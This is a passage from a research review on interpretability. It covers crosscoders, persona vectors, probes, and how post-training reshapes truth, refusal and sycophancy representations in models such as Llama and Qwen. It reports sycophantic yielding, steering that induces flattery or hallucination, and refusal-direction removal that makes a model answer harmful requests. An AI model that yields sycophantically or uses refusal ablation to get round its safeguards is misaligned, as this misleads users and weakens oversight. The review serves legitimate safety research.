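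*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in standard crosscoders. Of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, most were also present in the base model's activations. In some cases, the penalty had reduced a weak direction in the base model to zero. In others, the crosscoder had rebuilt the same concept in the base model from different features. Keeping only the strongest activations, as the DFC does, largely solved both problems for Gemma. But the DFC also prevents a reserved feature from having a direction in the other model, so a concept that both models have can still look exclusive.

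A search can also miss a real difference. The Llama and Qwen DFC accounts for 82% of the variance in the activations, and the other 18% could matter for behaviour. Minder and colleagues found that, over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that their crosscoders failed to rebuild carried at least as much of the difference between base and chat behaviour as the part they did rebuild. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten fine-tuned models. Two versions of a method that keeps only the strongest activations each found a feature with a confirmed effect on behaviour in only four of the models. A new method designed for small differences found one in all ten.

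A different loss can produce a dictionary that is almost entirely shared. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on small base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Their loss rewards a feature when its activation in one model also helps to reconstruct the activations of the others. All four models used most of the features about equally often, and the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. This doesn't contradict Jiralerspong and Bricken's results, because *SharedSAE* used smaller models and activations from later layers. Still, the number of exclusive features depends on the loss as well as on the models.

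Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, also found that models share many features. They mapped activations from four models into a common space, used a single dictionary for all of them, and compared the 32 most active features in each model on matching text. Any two models had about 24 of the 32 in common, an overlap of about 0.6 when the number of shared features is divided by the number active in either model.

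Two models that share a feature may use it differently. Ognev and colleagues scored each feature in each model on how well it reflects patterns in the input and how clearly it affects the output. Between models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 on average and the output scores at 0.48. A difference in behaviour could therefore come from what later layers do with a shared feature, and a search for features that only one model has would miss that cause.

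### Moving a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared features to translate a behaviour from one model to the other. They started with *persona vectors*, directions in Llama that make it act evil, hallucinate or be sycophantic. They found these vectors without using a crosscoder.

To translate the sycophancy vector, they chose the ten shared features whose Llama directions had the highest cosine similarity to it. They then averaged the same features' directions in Qwen, weighted by those similarities, and scaled the result to the length of the original vector. Steering with the translated vector made Qwen flatter the user and agree excessively, much as the original vector did in Llama. The other two vectors also had similar effects in both models. For example, the hallucination vector made both models invent Nobel Prize winners.

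The translated behaviour seems to come from a combination of features, each only loosely related to it. None of the ten features is simply a sycophancy feature. The closest, with a cosine similarity of 0.38, covers first-person pronouns and emotional language associated with narcissistic personalities. Others cover marketing, sarcasm and an assistant's offers of help.

The evidence consists of example responses rather than scores over many prompts. Translating through ten random shared features would show whether the choice of features matters. Translating the persona vectors with the stitching map would also be useful. If that map failed on sycophancy, which the shared features can translate, then its failure on floating islands would be only weak evidence that Qwen doesn't represent them.

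The result is especially relevant to opposed behaviour because Qwen 3 8B never flipped in Jeong's opinion test, while Llama 3.1 8B flipped in half the scenarios. Yet Qwen becomes sycophantic when researchers push its activations along the sycophancy direction. So a lack of the representations needed for sycophancy probably doesn't explain why Qwen never flipped. Its internal response to the user's objections may be weaker, or its later layers may need a stronger signal before they produce agreement. The steering experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers didn't measure how active the sycophancy direction was in either model when a user objected.

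The search also did not rule out an exclusive feature related to giving in. The prompt for flagging important features listed topics such as censorship, deception, violence and medical misinformation, plus a general category for other concerning behaviour, but it didn't mention sycophancy. The researchers did not examine all of the thousands of unflagged features by hand.

### Why shared geometry and exclusive features can coexist

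Two models can have a high RDM correlation, such as Jeong's 0.813 for emotions, and still have many exclusive features. Suppose one model's activation vector on a passage is *s* + *ge*, where *s* comes from shared features, *e* is the direction of an exclusive feature, and *g* is its activation. If the passages never mention Chinese politics, *g* will probably be close to zero for a feature like Qwen's, so the feature will have almost no effect on the RDM. If *g* is the same for every passage, subtracting the mean removes *ge*. The RDM changes only if the feature is more active for some emotions than for others.

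Researchers choose in advance which concepts to compare with an RDM, but they can use a crosscoder to search for differences in whatever text it is trained on. Two models could therefore arrange emotions in the same way even if one has features that the other lacks. The evidence also comes from mostly different models, since only Llama 3.1 8B is in both Jeong's emotion dataset and the crosscoder study.

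## Comparing one model before and after its behaviour is changed

Unrelated models such as Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B differ in many ways besides yielding, and those differences could mask an effect associated with it. A base model and its instruct version have the same architecture and pretraining, so any difference between them must come from the later training.

The shared starting point also allows tests that make no sense for unrelated models. The instruct model's weights begin as the base model's weights, so the axes of the two residual streams largely keep the same meaning. Researchers can therefore compare two concept vectors entry by entry, apply a probe trained on one model to the other, or copy activations from one model into the other while it runs. These tests can detect a rotation of all the concept vectors together, which does not affect an RDM correlation. Such a rotation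 may not stop probes from transferring, though. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on base models still worked on distilled successors whose representations had rotated.

One weakness of this design is that post-training (all training after pretraining) changes many behaviours at once, so researchers can't automatically attribute a change in representation to one of them. Another is that fine-tuning has side effects. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of three models on examples designed to teach no particular trait, and the models' behaviour still shifted. In Qwen3.5-9B, these shifts were about half as large as the usual side effects of training for a specific trait. A good comparison therefore needs a third copy of the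 model, fine-tuned only on neutral examples like these.

A related problem, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that a feature a sparse autoencoder finds in a fine-tuned model may not come from the fine-tuning. One remedy is to start with an autoencoder trained on the base model, then change the text and the model one at a time, retraining the autoencoder after each change.

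### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction training

Two of Jeong's papers together suggest that Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour changed a great deal between the base and instruct versions, while the arrangement of its emotion representations hardly changed. In *MTI*, the base model changed its opinion in none of the ten pressure scenarios and the instruct model in five. Reactivity, which measures how much the output changes with wording or setting, fell from 0.56 to 0.16. In the emotion study, the RDM correlation between the two versions was 0.950.

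The behavioural half of this comparison is weaker than it looks, because Jeong attributes the base model's flip rate of zero to a failure to engage rather than to firmness. A base model has not learned to hold a conversation, and the script counts a model as firm if it ignores the user or wanders off the subject. The base model's other scores fit this explanation. Under information overload, the quality of its answers fell to 17% of their normal level, compared with 94% for the instruct model. Yet it scored a perfect 1.00 for resisting false premises, which Jeong also puts down to non-engagement. Instruction training probably produced a model that takes part in the conversation and can therefore yield, rather than turning a firm model into a yielding one.

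The change in reactivity is also narrower than the name suggests. Jeong defines the score as the mean of two differences between paired answers, one in keywords and one in length, but the published scores for all ten models match the length difference alone. For Llama 3.1, the mean would still drop sharply, from about 0.46 before instruction training to 0.13 after it. Much of that drop could reflect the base model's tendency to produce text of erratic length. Jeong also ran the behavioural tests through Ollama, a program for running models locally, rather than in the fp16 set-up used for the emotion study.

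The RDM correlations between base and instruct versions are high in all five of Jeong's "mature" families:

| Model | Correlation between base and instruct RDMs |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.985 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.975 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.950 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.918 |

Their mean is 0.950, although Jeong gives it as 0.927. Jeong calls the effect of training on these models negligible. That description fits Mistral and Qwen better than Llama 3.2, whose instruct version is no more similar to its own base version than to the instruct version of Llama 3.1 (0.919), a separate, larger model. The choice of layer can't explain this, because Jeong's rule selected the same layer in both versions of Llama 3.2.

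The base models of the five families also resemble each other about as closely as the instruct models do. Most of the shared emotion geometry therefore seems to form during pretraining, before the models learn to yield to a user or stand firm.

Gemma-3 1B is the exception, with a correlation of only 0.190. Jeong hypothesises, based on this one model, that post-training reshapes a geometry only if it is still immature. Part of the evidence is that the standard deviation of Gemma's RDM fell from 0.333 to 0.165. But Jeong treats a high standard deviation as a sign that a model distinguishes emotions well, and the base model, which the hypothesis requires to be immature, has the highest in the dataset. The two RDMs also come from different depths, layer 9 and layer 15 of 26. The base model is also extremely anisotropic and has numerical problems in fp16, so the low correlation is poor evidence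 that post-training reshaped its geometry.

### Directions for truth and refusal

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines representations closer to what post-training aims to change. It compares the base model, the final instruct model, and a version with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Most of the results are for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

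Du and colleagues first located factual knowledge using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied a single activation from the model's run on the true statement into its run on the false one, then measured how far the answer shifted towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token mapped where the relevant information lies. Across seven datasets, the maps for base and instruct Llama correlated at 0.98 or more. The researchers had set the weaker half of each map's range to zero, which hides small differences, but the main locations clearly match.

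Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. The post-trained model's later layers can evidently still use the old representations of facts, while the base model's later layers can't use all of the new ones.

Du and colleagues found a direction for truth in each of the three versions of Llama by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. The three directions were very similar. A probe from the base model classified the instruct model's activations about as accurately as the instruct model's own probe, differing by less than four percentage points on six test sets. Adding the base model's direction to the instruct model's activations also flipped its answers as effectively as adding the instruct model's own direction.

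The direction for refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues calculated it the same way from harmful and harmless requests, then tested it on the instruct version of Llama. Removing a direction that controls refusal should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

| Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
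|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the instruct model, but adding it to the SFT model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so the direction has some connection to refusal. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and its direction may mostly represent how harmful a request is. If so, post-training built a new direction for the decision to refuse. Du and colleagues also chose the most effective layer and token position for each direction, so the low similarity could partly come from comparing different places in the network.

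Changes in confidence were harder to explain. Post-trained models assign different probabilities to their answers than base models do. One possible cause was "entropy neurons", which spread out or concentrate the output probabilities without changing which token is most likely. But both versions had the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so these neurons can't explain the difference.

An earlier result suggested that training can change a model's behaviour without removing what produced the original behaviour. Du and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that preference training to reduce toxicity left the vectors that promote toxic text in place, and the model learned to bypass them.

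### Persona vectors from the start of pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) investigated when persona vectors first form. The sycophancy vector that Jiralerspong and Bricken translated from Llama to Qwen is one example of a persona vector. The paper adapted a method that Chen and colleagues (2025) had developed for instruct models. Their method can also be used to monitor fine-tuning.

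Moskvoretskii and colleagues had 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B continue text about a character called Alex, who had either a trait or its opposite. At each checkpoint, they took the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the trait's vector. The traits were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, although humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and kept changing afterwards. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but early vectors could still steer the finished instruct model. On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, the sycophancy vector moved the least of the four.

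Post-training mainly changed how strongly the model responded to the vectors. OLMo-3 goes through three stages: SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. SFT weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors, and reinforcement learning changed little further. The researchers scaled each added vector to the size of the model's activations, so larger activations after training can't explain the drop. Later layers may have become less responsive to the same direction, or the model's own direction for a trait may have turned slightly away from the one found in the base model.

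Post-training generally weakened the vectors less in a second model, Apertus-8B, but evil vectors from the first 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the instruct version.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues, like Jiralerspong and Bricken, did not measure how active the sycophancy vector is when a user objects. We would need that measurement to compare models that give in with models that hold firm.

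### A concept that goes missing in context

The clearest case for a change in representation comes from *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama 3 with 9,232 prompts about racial stereotypes. Explicit prompts asked the model whether it agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to match such words itself.

The 70-billion-parameter base model gave biased answers to 49.6% of explicit prompts and 64.1% of implicit ones. For the instruct model, the figures were 8.1% and 91.4%. On implicit prompts, 50% means no bias. Post-training had therefore greatly reduced explicit bias but sharply increased implicit bias. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the instruct model's implicit figure fell to 38.5%. When the prompt presented the words as colours, it was 93.6%. The model therefore seemed to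 treat "black" and "white" as colours in the original prompts. Sun and colleagues still count these answers as biased because a reader could plausibly take them as racial.

They checked the internal representation in the 8-billion-parameter versions. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from an implicit prompt and inserted them into a question about whether a masked word refers to race or colour. The *race-blind score* is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race", averaged over all layers.

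| Words in the implicit prompt | Instruct model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same words, presented as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names associated with race | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the instruct model, the ambiguous words score almost exactly like colours and very differently from names. The model can represent race but doesn't do so for these words in this context, so the difference is in its internal state on a given input.

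The evidence that post-training caused the change is weaker. Sun and colleagues take the base model's score near zero to mean that it represents race and colour about equally. But its score is also near zero for unambiguous names and colours, so the test barely distinguishes the two meanings in the base model. Each model also interprets its own activations by answering multiple-choice questions, which a base model may be bad at. Inserting the base model's activations into the instruct model would remove this difference in answering ability, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that such transfers usually work.

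Interventions on the instruct model are stronger evidence for the link with behaviour. Sun and colleagues replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", which reduced implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms reduced implicit bias to 42.3% when it changed only layers 1 to 20, and to 58.7% when it changed only layers 21 to 32. The claim that the model fails to represent race in its early layers rests mainly on these interventions, because the race-blind score averages over all layers.

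Sun and colleagues propose that when a model represents race, this activates its safety training and the model then avoids the stereotype. The smaller model fits this account poorly, because its instruct version gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, where race is obvious, compared with 8.1% for the larger model. The internal measurements were taken on the smaller model, which largely lacks the contrast they are meant to explain.

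### Legal principles before and after post-training

An experiment on US constitutional law also gave a different result from Jeong's. Claude Opus 4.5 read 49 landmark Supreme Court opinions and scored how far each of five principles, such as free expression and due process, had driven the decision. Base and instruct models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then processed the facts of each case and a question about how the court should rule. The experimenter fitted a regression to predict the scores from the models' activations at the last token.

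The regression beat more than 99% of regressions on shuffled scores for instruct models in every family except Qwen 2.5 32B, but it did not consistently beat them for base models. The gap between the instruct and base models was largest in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 27B.

The next step was to copy activations from the instruct models into the base models, at the layers where the regression worked best. In Gemma 2 27B, this made the base model discuss the relevant principles much as the instruct model did. Patching failed in most of the other models, which wrote largely incoherent text and usually named none of the target principles in any of the twelve test cases. The patched Qwen 2.5 7B base model named them in ten cases, compared with seven for its instruct version. But Qwen's base models had already shown more signs of the legal principles before patching, so this is weak evidence that the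 copied activations restored anything.

Base models may still have a concept of due process, since a failed probe can't prove that a representation is absent, and forty-nine cases are very few for a regression on thousands of dimensions. The result may also depend on which token is probed. At the end of a question, an instruct model is about to generate an answer, and its activations may already reflect the principles that the answer will mention. A base model isn't trained to answer at that point and may encode the same principles earlier in the text. Repeating the regression on activations averaged over the facts of the case would help to separate representation of the law from preparation to answer.

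### Training one model in opposite directions

Base and instruct models differ in many ways besides whether they yield, so a more direct test is to train copies of one model towards opposite behaviours. Hunter and colleagues came close to doing this. In their main experiments, they increased 24 traits, including sycophancy and power-seeking, one at a time. For seven traits, they also fine-tuned models in the opposite direction.

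An earlier version of the project measured how fine-tuning moved the activations of Qwen3-8B-Base. It trained 24 copies, each towards a different trait, and averaged each copy's change in activations at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between pairs of these shifts were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. If opposite behaviours required opposite changes inside the model, some pairs should have pointed in opposite directions and had negative cosines.

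Part of the reason is that every copy moved in a common direction, which made up about 52% of the length of each shift. Two shifts that share this component but are otherwise at right angles have a cosine of 0.52², or about 0.27. If the remaining parts were exactly opposite, the cosine would be about −0.46, so strong opposition would still have been visible. After Hunter and colleagues removed the common direction, traits that their behavioural analysis had identified as opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs (*p* = 0.68).

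This resembles Jeong's result for Qwen and Llama, with the advantage that all the copies started from the same model. But caring about humans and acquiring resources are different traits, not high and low versions of one trait. The neutral prompts may also have given the models little opportunity to show either trait. The closest match to a yielding model and a firm one would be the seven traits that Hunter and colleagues trained in both directions, but they don't report activations for those.

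In later experiments on Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning tended to make the instruct model refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user, whatever the target trait. Across the 24 traits, the average change correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the instruct model and its base version. Fine-tuning apparently undid some of the earlier post-training. Without a neutral control, researchers could mistake this partial return to the base model for an internal change specific to yielding.

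Fine-tuning can also separate models' representations without making the models behave in opposite ways. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) describes base models fine-tuned into six experts, each for a different cognitive domain. The experts' representations of the same text grew further apart in deeper layers, reaching 1.4 to 6.8 times the separation produced by prompts alone. Two models that behave in opposite ways because their weights differ may therefore differ more internally than one model under two system prompts, even when the difference in behaviour is the same.

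### Which representations training moves

Post-training mostly preserves the representations that a model already needs to predict ordinary text. These include the arrangement of emotions, the locations where facts are stored and the direction that separates true statements from false ones. Directions for traits such as sycophancy also largely survive, since human writing contains many flatterers and villains. Consistent with this, Minder and colleagues used crosscoders and found that most features that seemed new in a chat model were already present in its base model.

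The larger changes involve the model's role as an assistant. After post-training, the refusal direction is substantially different and the sycophancy vector has a weaker effect. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that training can also change which concept an ambiguous word activates, as early as the first half of the network. Differences in behaviour can therefore arise earlier than in Jeong's proposal for Qwen and Llama, in which they arise only in the last layers, after a shared representation.

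Yielding to a user is a way of responding, so it probably has more in common with refusal than with the arrangement of emotions. If so, the difference between a model that yields and one that holds firm is unlikely to appear in 21 emotion vectors taken from short passages. It is more likely to appear in how strongly each model represents the user's disapproval during an argument, and in whether a model still represents its original answer as true when it yields.

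## Reading a model's internal states against what it says

To find out whether a model still encodes an answer it no longer gives, researchers compare what they can read from its activations with what it outputs. Using a single model avoids the confounds of comparing two unrelated ones, but the activation readings and the outputs can still differ because the two measurements are poorly matched.

### Facts that models encode but do not state

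As *Structured but Silent* (2026) recounts, Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that internal states can track whether a statement is true even when the output is confidently false. The most careful definition of this kind of gap comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They measure how well a score *S* ranks possible answers to a question *q*:

*K* = (number of pairs with *S*(*q*, correct) > *S*(*q*, incorrect)) / (number of pairs),

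where each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer. If a question has two correct answers, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and three incorrect ones, there are six pairs. A score that ranks five of them properly has a *K* of 0.83.

The score can be external or internal. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked if the answer is correct. Their internal score was a linear probe on the hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal score gives a significantly higher *K* than every external one.

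They tested the instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model mark them. The probe's *K* was higher than the external scores' *K* in all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama, so models differ in how much of what they encode reaches their outputs.

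For 9% of questions, the model never generated the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. This is less surprising if there were few distinct wrong answers, since with only four, a random score would rank the correct answer first a fifth of the time.

The comparison favours the probe because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the external scores had no training. The probe couldn't have learned the test answers this way, but it could have learned general cues, for example that certain kinds of names are more often right. The definition also covers every possible external score, but they tested only three.

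Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found that the activations of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the model that yields in Jeong's pair, were a better guide to the right answer than its output probabilities. Using 50 multiple-choice science questions, they averaged the difference between the model's activations for right and wrong answers to get a direction. On new questions, the answer furthest along this direction was correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the answer the model gave the highest probability.

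On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the same method gained 38 to 52 percentage points across five models. But the directions for different tests were nearly at right angles, and the direction from science questions did not work on TruthfulQA. Each direction may therefore partly capture features of correct answers in one dataset, such as cautious wording. A classifier trained only on the text of the same 50 questions would show how much. Another version of the paper, titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, also seems to reach a more sceptical conclusion.

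### When only the cut-off is wrong

Some knowledge that appears to be hidden in a model's internal states is also visible in its output scores. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered YES every time and was therefore right exactly half the time. But its margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, varied with the evidence. For example, if the margin is 6 when the right answer is YES and 4 when it is NO, the model always answers YES because both margins are above zero. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 5 would make every answer correct. In the actual model, the margins were centred about 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off. Anyone with access to the output scores could correct for this bias without looking at hidden states.

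A result from medicine has a similar problem. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished hazardous clinical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two numbers measure different things. The AUROC is the probability that a random hazardous case gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so unlike the detection rate, it doesn't depend on a cut-off. A model could rank every hazardous case above every harmless one and still miss 55% of hazards because its cut-off was too high. The gap matters to patients either way, but it doesn't show that the written answers contain less information than the activations.

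This objection does not apply to Gekhman and colleagues' work, because *K* depends only on how a score ranks the answers. Adding a constant to every answer's score leaves *K* unchanged.

A different cut-off is also one of the simplest ways two opposed models could differ in readout. One might retract its answer only at a much higher score for agreement than the other.

### Negation and late shortcuts

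Later layers can also work against a correct intermediate result. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts that differ only by a negation, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, it compared the model's scores for two answers, one correct for each prompt.

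The models chose correctly on 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation but on 45% to 58% of those with it. Yet in at least 95% of pairs, adding the negation shifted the scores towards the right answer. Zhou and colleagues call this percentage *sensitivity*. If "frog" scores 5 points higher than "mammal" without "not" and 1 point higher with it, the pair counts towards sensitivity even though the model still answers "frog".

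Sensitivity comes from the output scores, not from hidden states. The accuracy figures also show more processing of negation than they seem to. A model that ignored "not" would give the same answer to both prompts in a pair, so if it got 95% of the positive prompts right, it would get only about 5% of the negated ones right. An accuracy of 50% on the negated prompts therefore means that "not" often changes the answer.

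The internal evidence comes from a closer study of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Attention first moves information about "not" to the position of the negated word. In the middle layers, it then carries a combined representation of the negated phrase to the end of the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues converted the outputs of these attention layers directly into word scores, they found concepts related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of examples. For "not gas", the layers promoted "solid". They also suppressed the negated word, though to a lesser extent.

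Attention in later layers then promotes words that commonly go with the negated word, such as "frog" when the negated word is "amphibian". To test whether this causes the errors, Zhou and colleagues blocked attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that each token could attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | Sensitivity | Accuracy with late attention blocked |
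|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The improvement is large and appears in every model, but its size is somewhat optimistic because the last column uses the best starting layer for each model. About a third of the answers are still wrong, so late shortcuts can't be the only problem. Still, this is good evidence that a model can build a suitable representation halfway through its layers and lose it before the output. Jeong also attributes the difference between Qwen and Llama to later layers, but without this kind of evidence in the case of yielding.

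### Reading the input and producing the answer

A gap can also appear between positions in the text. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, had Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 models answer yes-or-no questions about short texts. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a description is plausible, for example that Ali is 35 years older than Wei and is Wei's child.

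Waldis and colleagues put the instruction before or after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples. They then trained probes to predict the right answer from two sets of activations, one averaged over the tokens of the text being judged and the other over the answer's tokens.

| Measure | Text being judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variation in probe accuracy between prompt formats | ±0.7 points | ±2.2 points |
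| Correlation of probe accuracy with the model's own accuracy (Kendall's τ) | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| Change in probe accuracy when no later token can attend to the instruction | −0.8 points | −3.0 points |

Blocking attention to the instruction everywhere reduced the model's own accuracy by 58 points, while blocking it only for the text's tokens reduced accuracy by 4. The instruction therefore seems to have little influence on how the model encodes the text and much more on how it produces an answer.

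The 58-point drop overstates the loss of relevant information, as Waldis and colleagues acknowledge. Without the instruction, the model may not produce a plain "yes" or "no", and the scoring counts anything else as wrong. This could explain why the probes on the answer tokens lost only 3 points.

The correlation of 0.62 may also be partly an artefact of which tokens were probed. If the answer tokens include the "yes" or "no" that the model has just written, a probe can detect the model's answer from that word. This is consistent with the finding that predictions from the answer tokens matched the model's behaviour best in the earliest layers, where each vector still mostly encodes its own token.

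The encoding of the text is still relevant to behaviour. The correlation of −0.15 compares averages across models, tasks and prompt formats, but across individual questions, probe predictions from the text correlated positively with the model's answers in all five tasks, from 0.15 to 0.37. For predictions from the answer tokens, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.70.

Stable probe accuracy means only that the right answer remained about equally easy to read from the activations, which may still have changed in other ways. For example, an instruction to be agreeable could strengthen a representation of the user's mood without changing this accuracy.

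Waldis and colleagues also found that base and instruct models encoded about the same amount of information in the text being judged, but instruct models encoded substantially more in their answer tokens. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that post-training changes the refusal direction but leaves the truth direction mostly unchanged. If yielding follows the same pattern, a comparison of two opposed models should include activations from their replies as well as from the user's message.

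### The modes of sycophancy

*Gotta Catch them all* reports a mismatch between activations and outputs in the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B, which responded to 948 situations involving social pressure while playing different characters. Three of the characters were sycophantic: a warm character who values harmony, a flatterer who wants approval, and a conflict-avoider who fears a bad reaction. A fourth, neutral character responded honestly and kept its own view when it believed it was right.

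The two headline figures show which sycophantic character was closest to the neutral one:

| Closest character | Activations at layer 18 | Text of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-avoider | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Warm character | 8.6% | 25.0% |
| Flatterer | 6.8% | 54.2% |

Neither figure measures how sycophantic the model is. The neutral character is closer to the conflict-avoider (DCA) than to the other two characters, but the paper overstates this by placing it "inside the DCA region". The paper's own cluster analysis separates all four characters perfectly. The neutral character's replies were also much less sycophantic, with an average score of 0.35 out of 1, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for the other three.

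The figure for replies reflects small differences between the characters. The average cosine similarity to the neutral replies was 0.648 for the flatterer, 0.627 for the warm character and 0.609 for the conflict-avoider. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the description of its character but before it has written anything. Because the two columns differ in both the material and the measure of similarity, their disagreement is weak evidence that the model's replies conceal a different internal state. By both measures, the warm character and the conflict-avoider are the most similar pair of sycophantic characters, and the flatterer and the conflict-avoider are the least similar.

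A second contrast in the paper looks stronger, but the two methods it compares had different information. Probes identified the character from activations with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, while GPT-4o-mini, given only the replies, identified it 57.8% of the time. (With a fifth character included as a control, chance was 20%.) Each character had its own description in the prompt, so a probe only had to detect which description the model had read. The probe also had training examples, which GPT-4o-mini did not.

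To rule out the first explanation, the experimenters wrote 80 scenarios without any character descriptions. A new probe distinguished the three kinds of sycophancy with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each kind had its own type of scenario: someone vulnerable who wants reassurance, a chance of social reward, or a hostile person who might retaliate. The probe may therefore have detected the type of scenario rather than how the model would respond.

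A better test applied the probe trained on the character descriptions to the new scenarios. After a correction for the overall shift that the descriptions cause, its accuracy was 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, compared with 33.3% for chance. So the activations have something in common when the model plays a conflict-avoider and when it faces a hostile person. This could be a tendency to give in or a representation of hostility, which a firm model would also need.

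### Where words and activations agree

In other tasks, a model's answers do reflect its internal geometry. *From Associations to Activations* collected more than 17.5 million word-association trials from eight instruct models, using 5,000 common nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model was given a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two most related to the cue. In free association, it wrote five words of its own. Two cues count as similar in behaviour if they lead to similar responses.

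Averaged over models and layers, the similarities from forced choice correlated at 0.43 with those between hidden states, while the similarities from free association correlated at only 0.18. The models, nouns and activations were the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes from the behavioural test. According to the paper, free responses are spread over a huge vocabulary, so two related cues may share few of them. A weak correlation between behaviour and representation can therefore be due to a noisy behavioural test. Jeong's flip rates, based on only ten scenarios per model, are much noisier than either test.

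The geometry of other models predicted a model's geometry better than its own behaviour did. The average geometry of the other seven models correlated at 0.74 with that of the eighth. Together with two older sets of word representations, this average explained 56.9% of the variance in hidden-state similarity for words held out of the fitting. Adding the model's own associations raised this to 58.7%. Behaviour therefore provides some information specific to the individual model, but captures only a small part of what distinguishes its geometry from the others'. These are correlations across thousands of ordinary nouns, so they don't show that differences in geometry cause differences in answers.

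### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe may read information that the model doesn't use, just as the toy model with a readout of (1, 0) never uses the second coordinate. *Before the Choice* cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that probes on trained networks can be highly accurate on properties that a model doesn't need for its task.

Because a model's activations are computed from the prompt, a probe with enough training may also learn to work out an answer that the model never computed. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those just as well, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Waldis and colleagues ran this check, and their probes did much better on the real labels. Another safeguard is to remove the information from the activations and see whether the model's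 behaviour changes.

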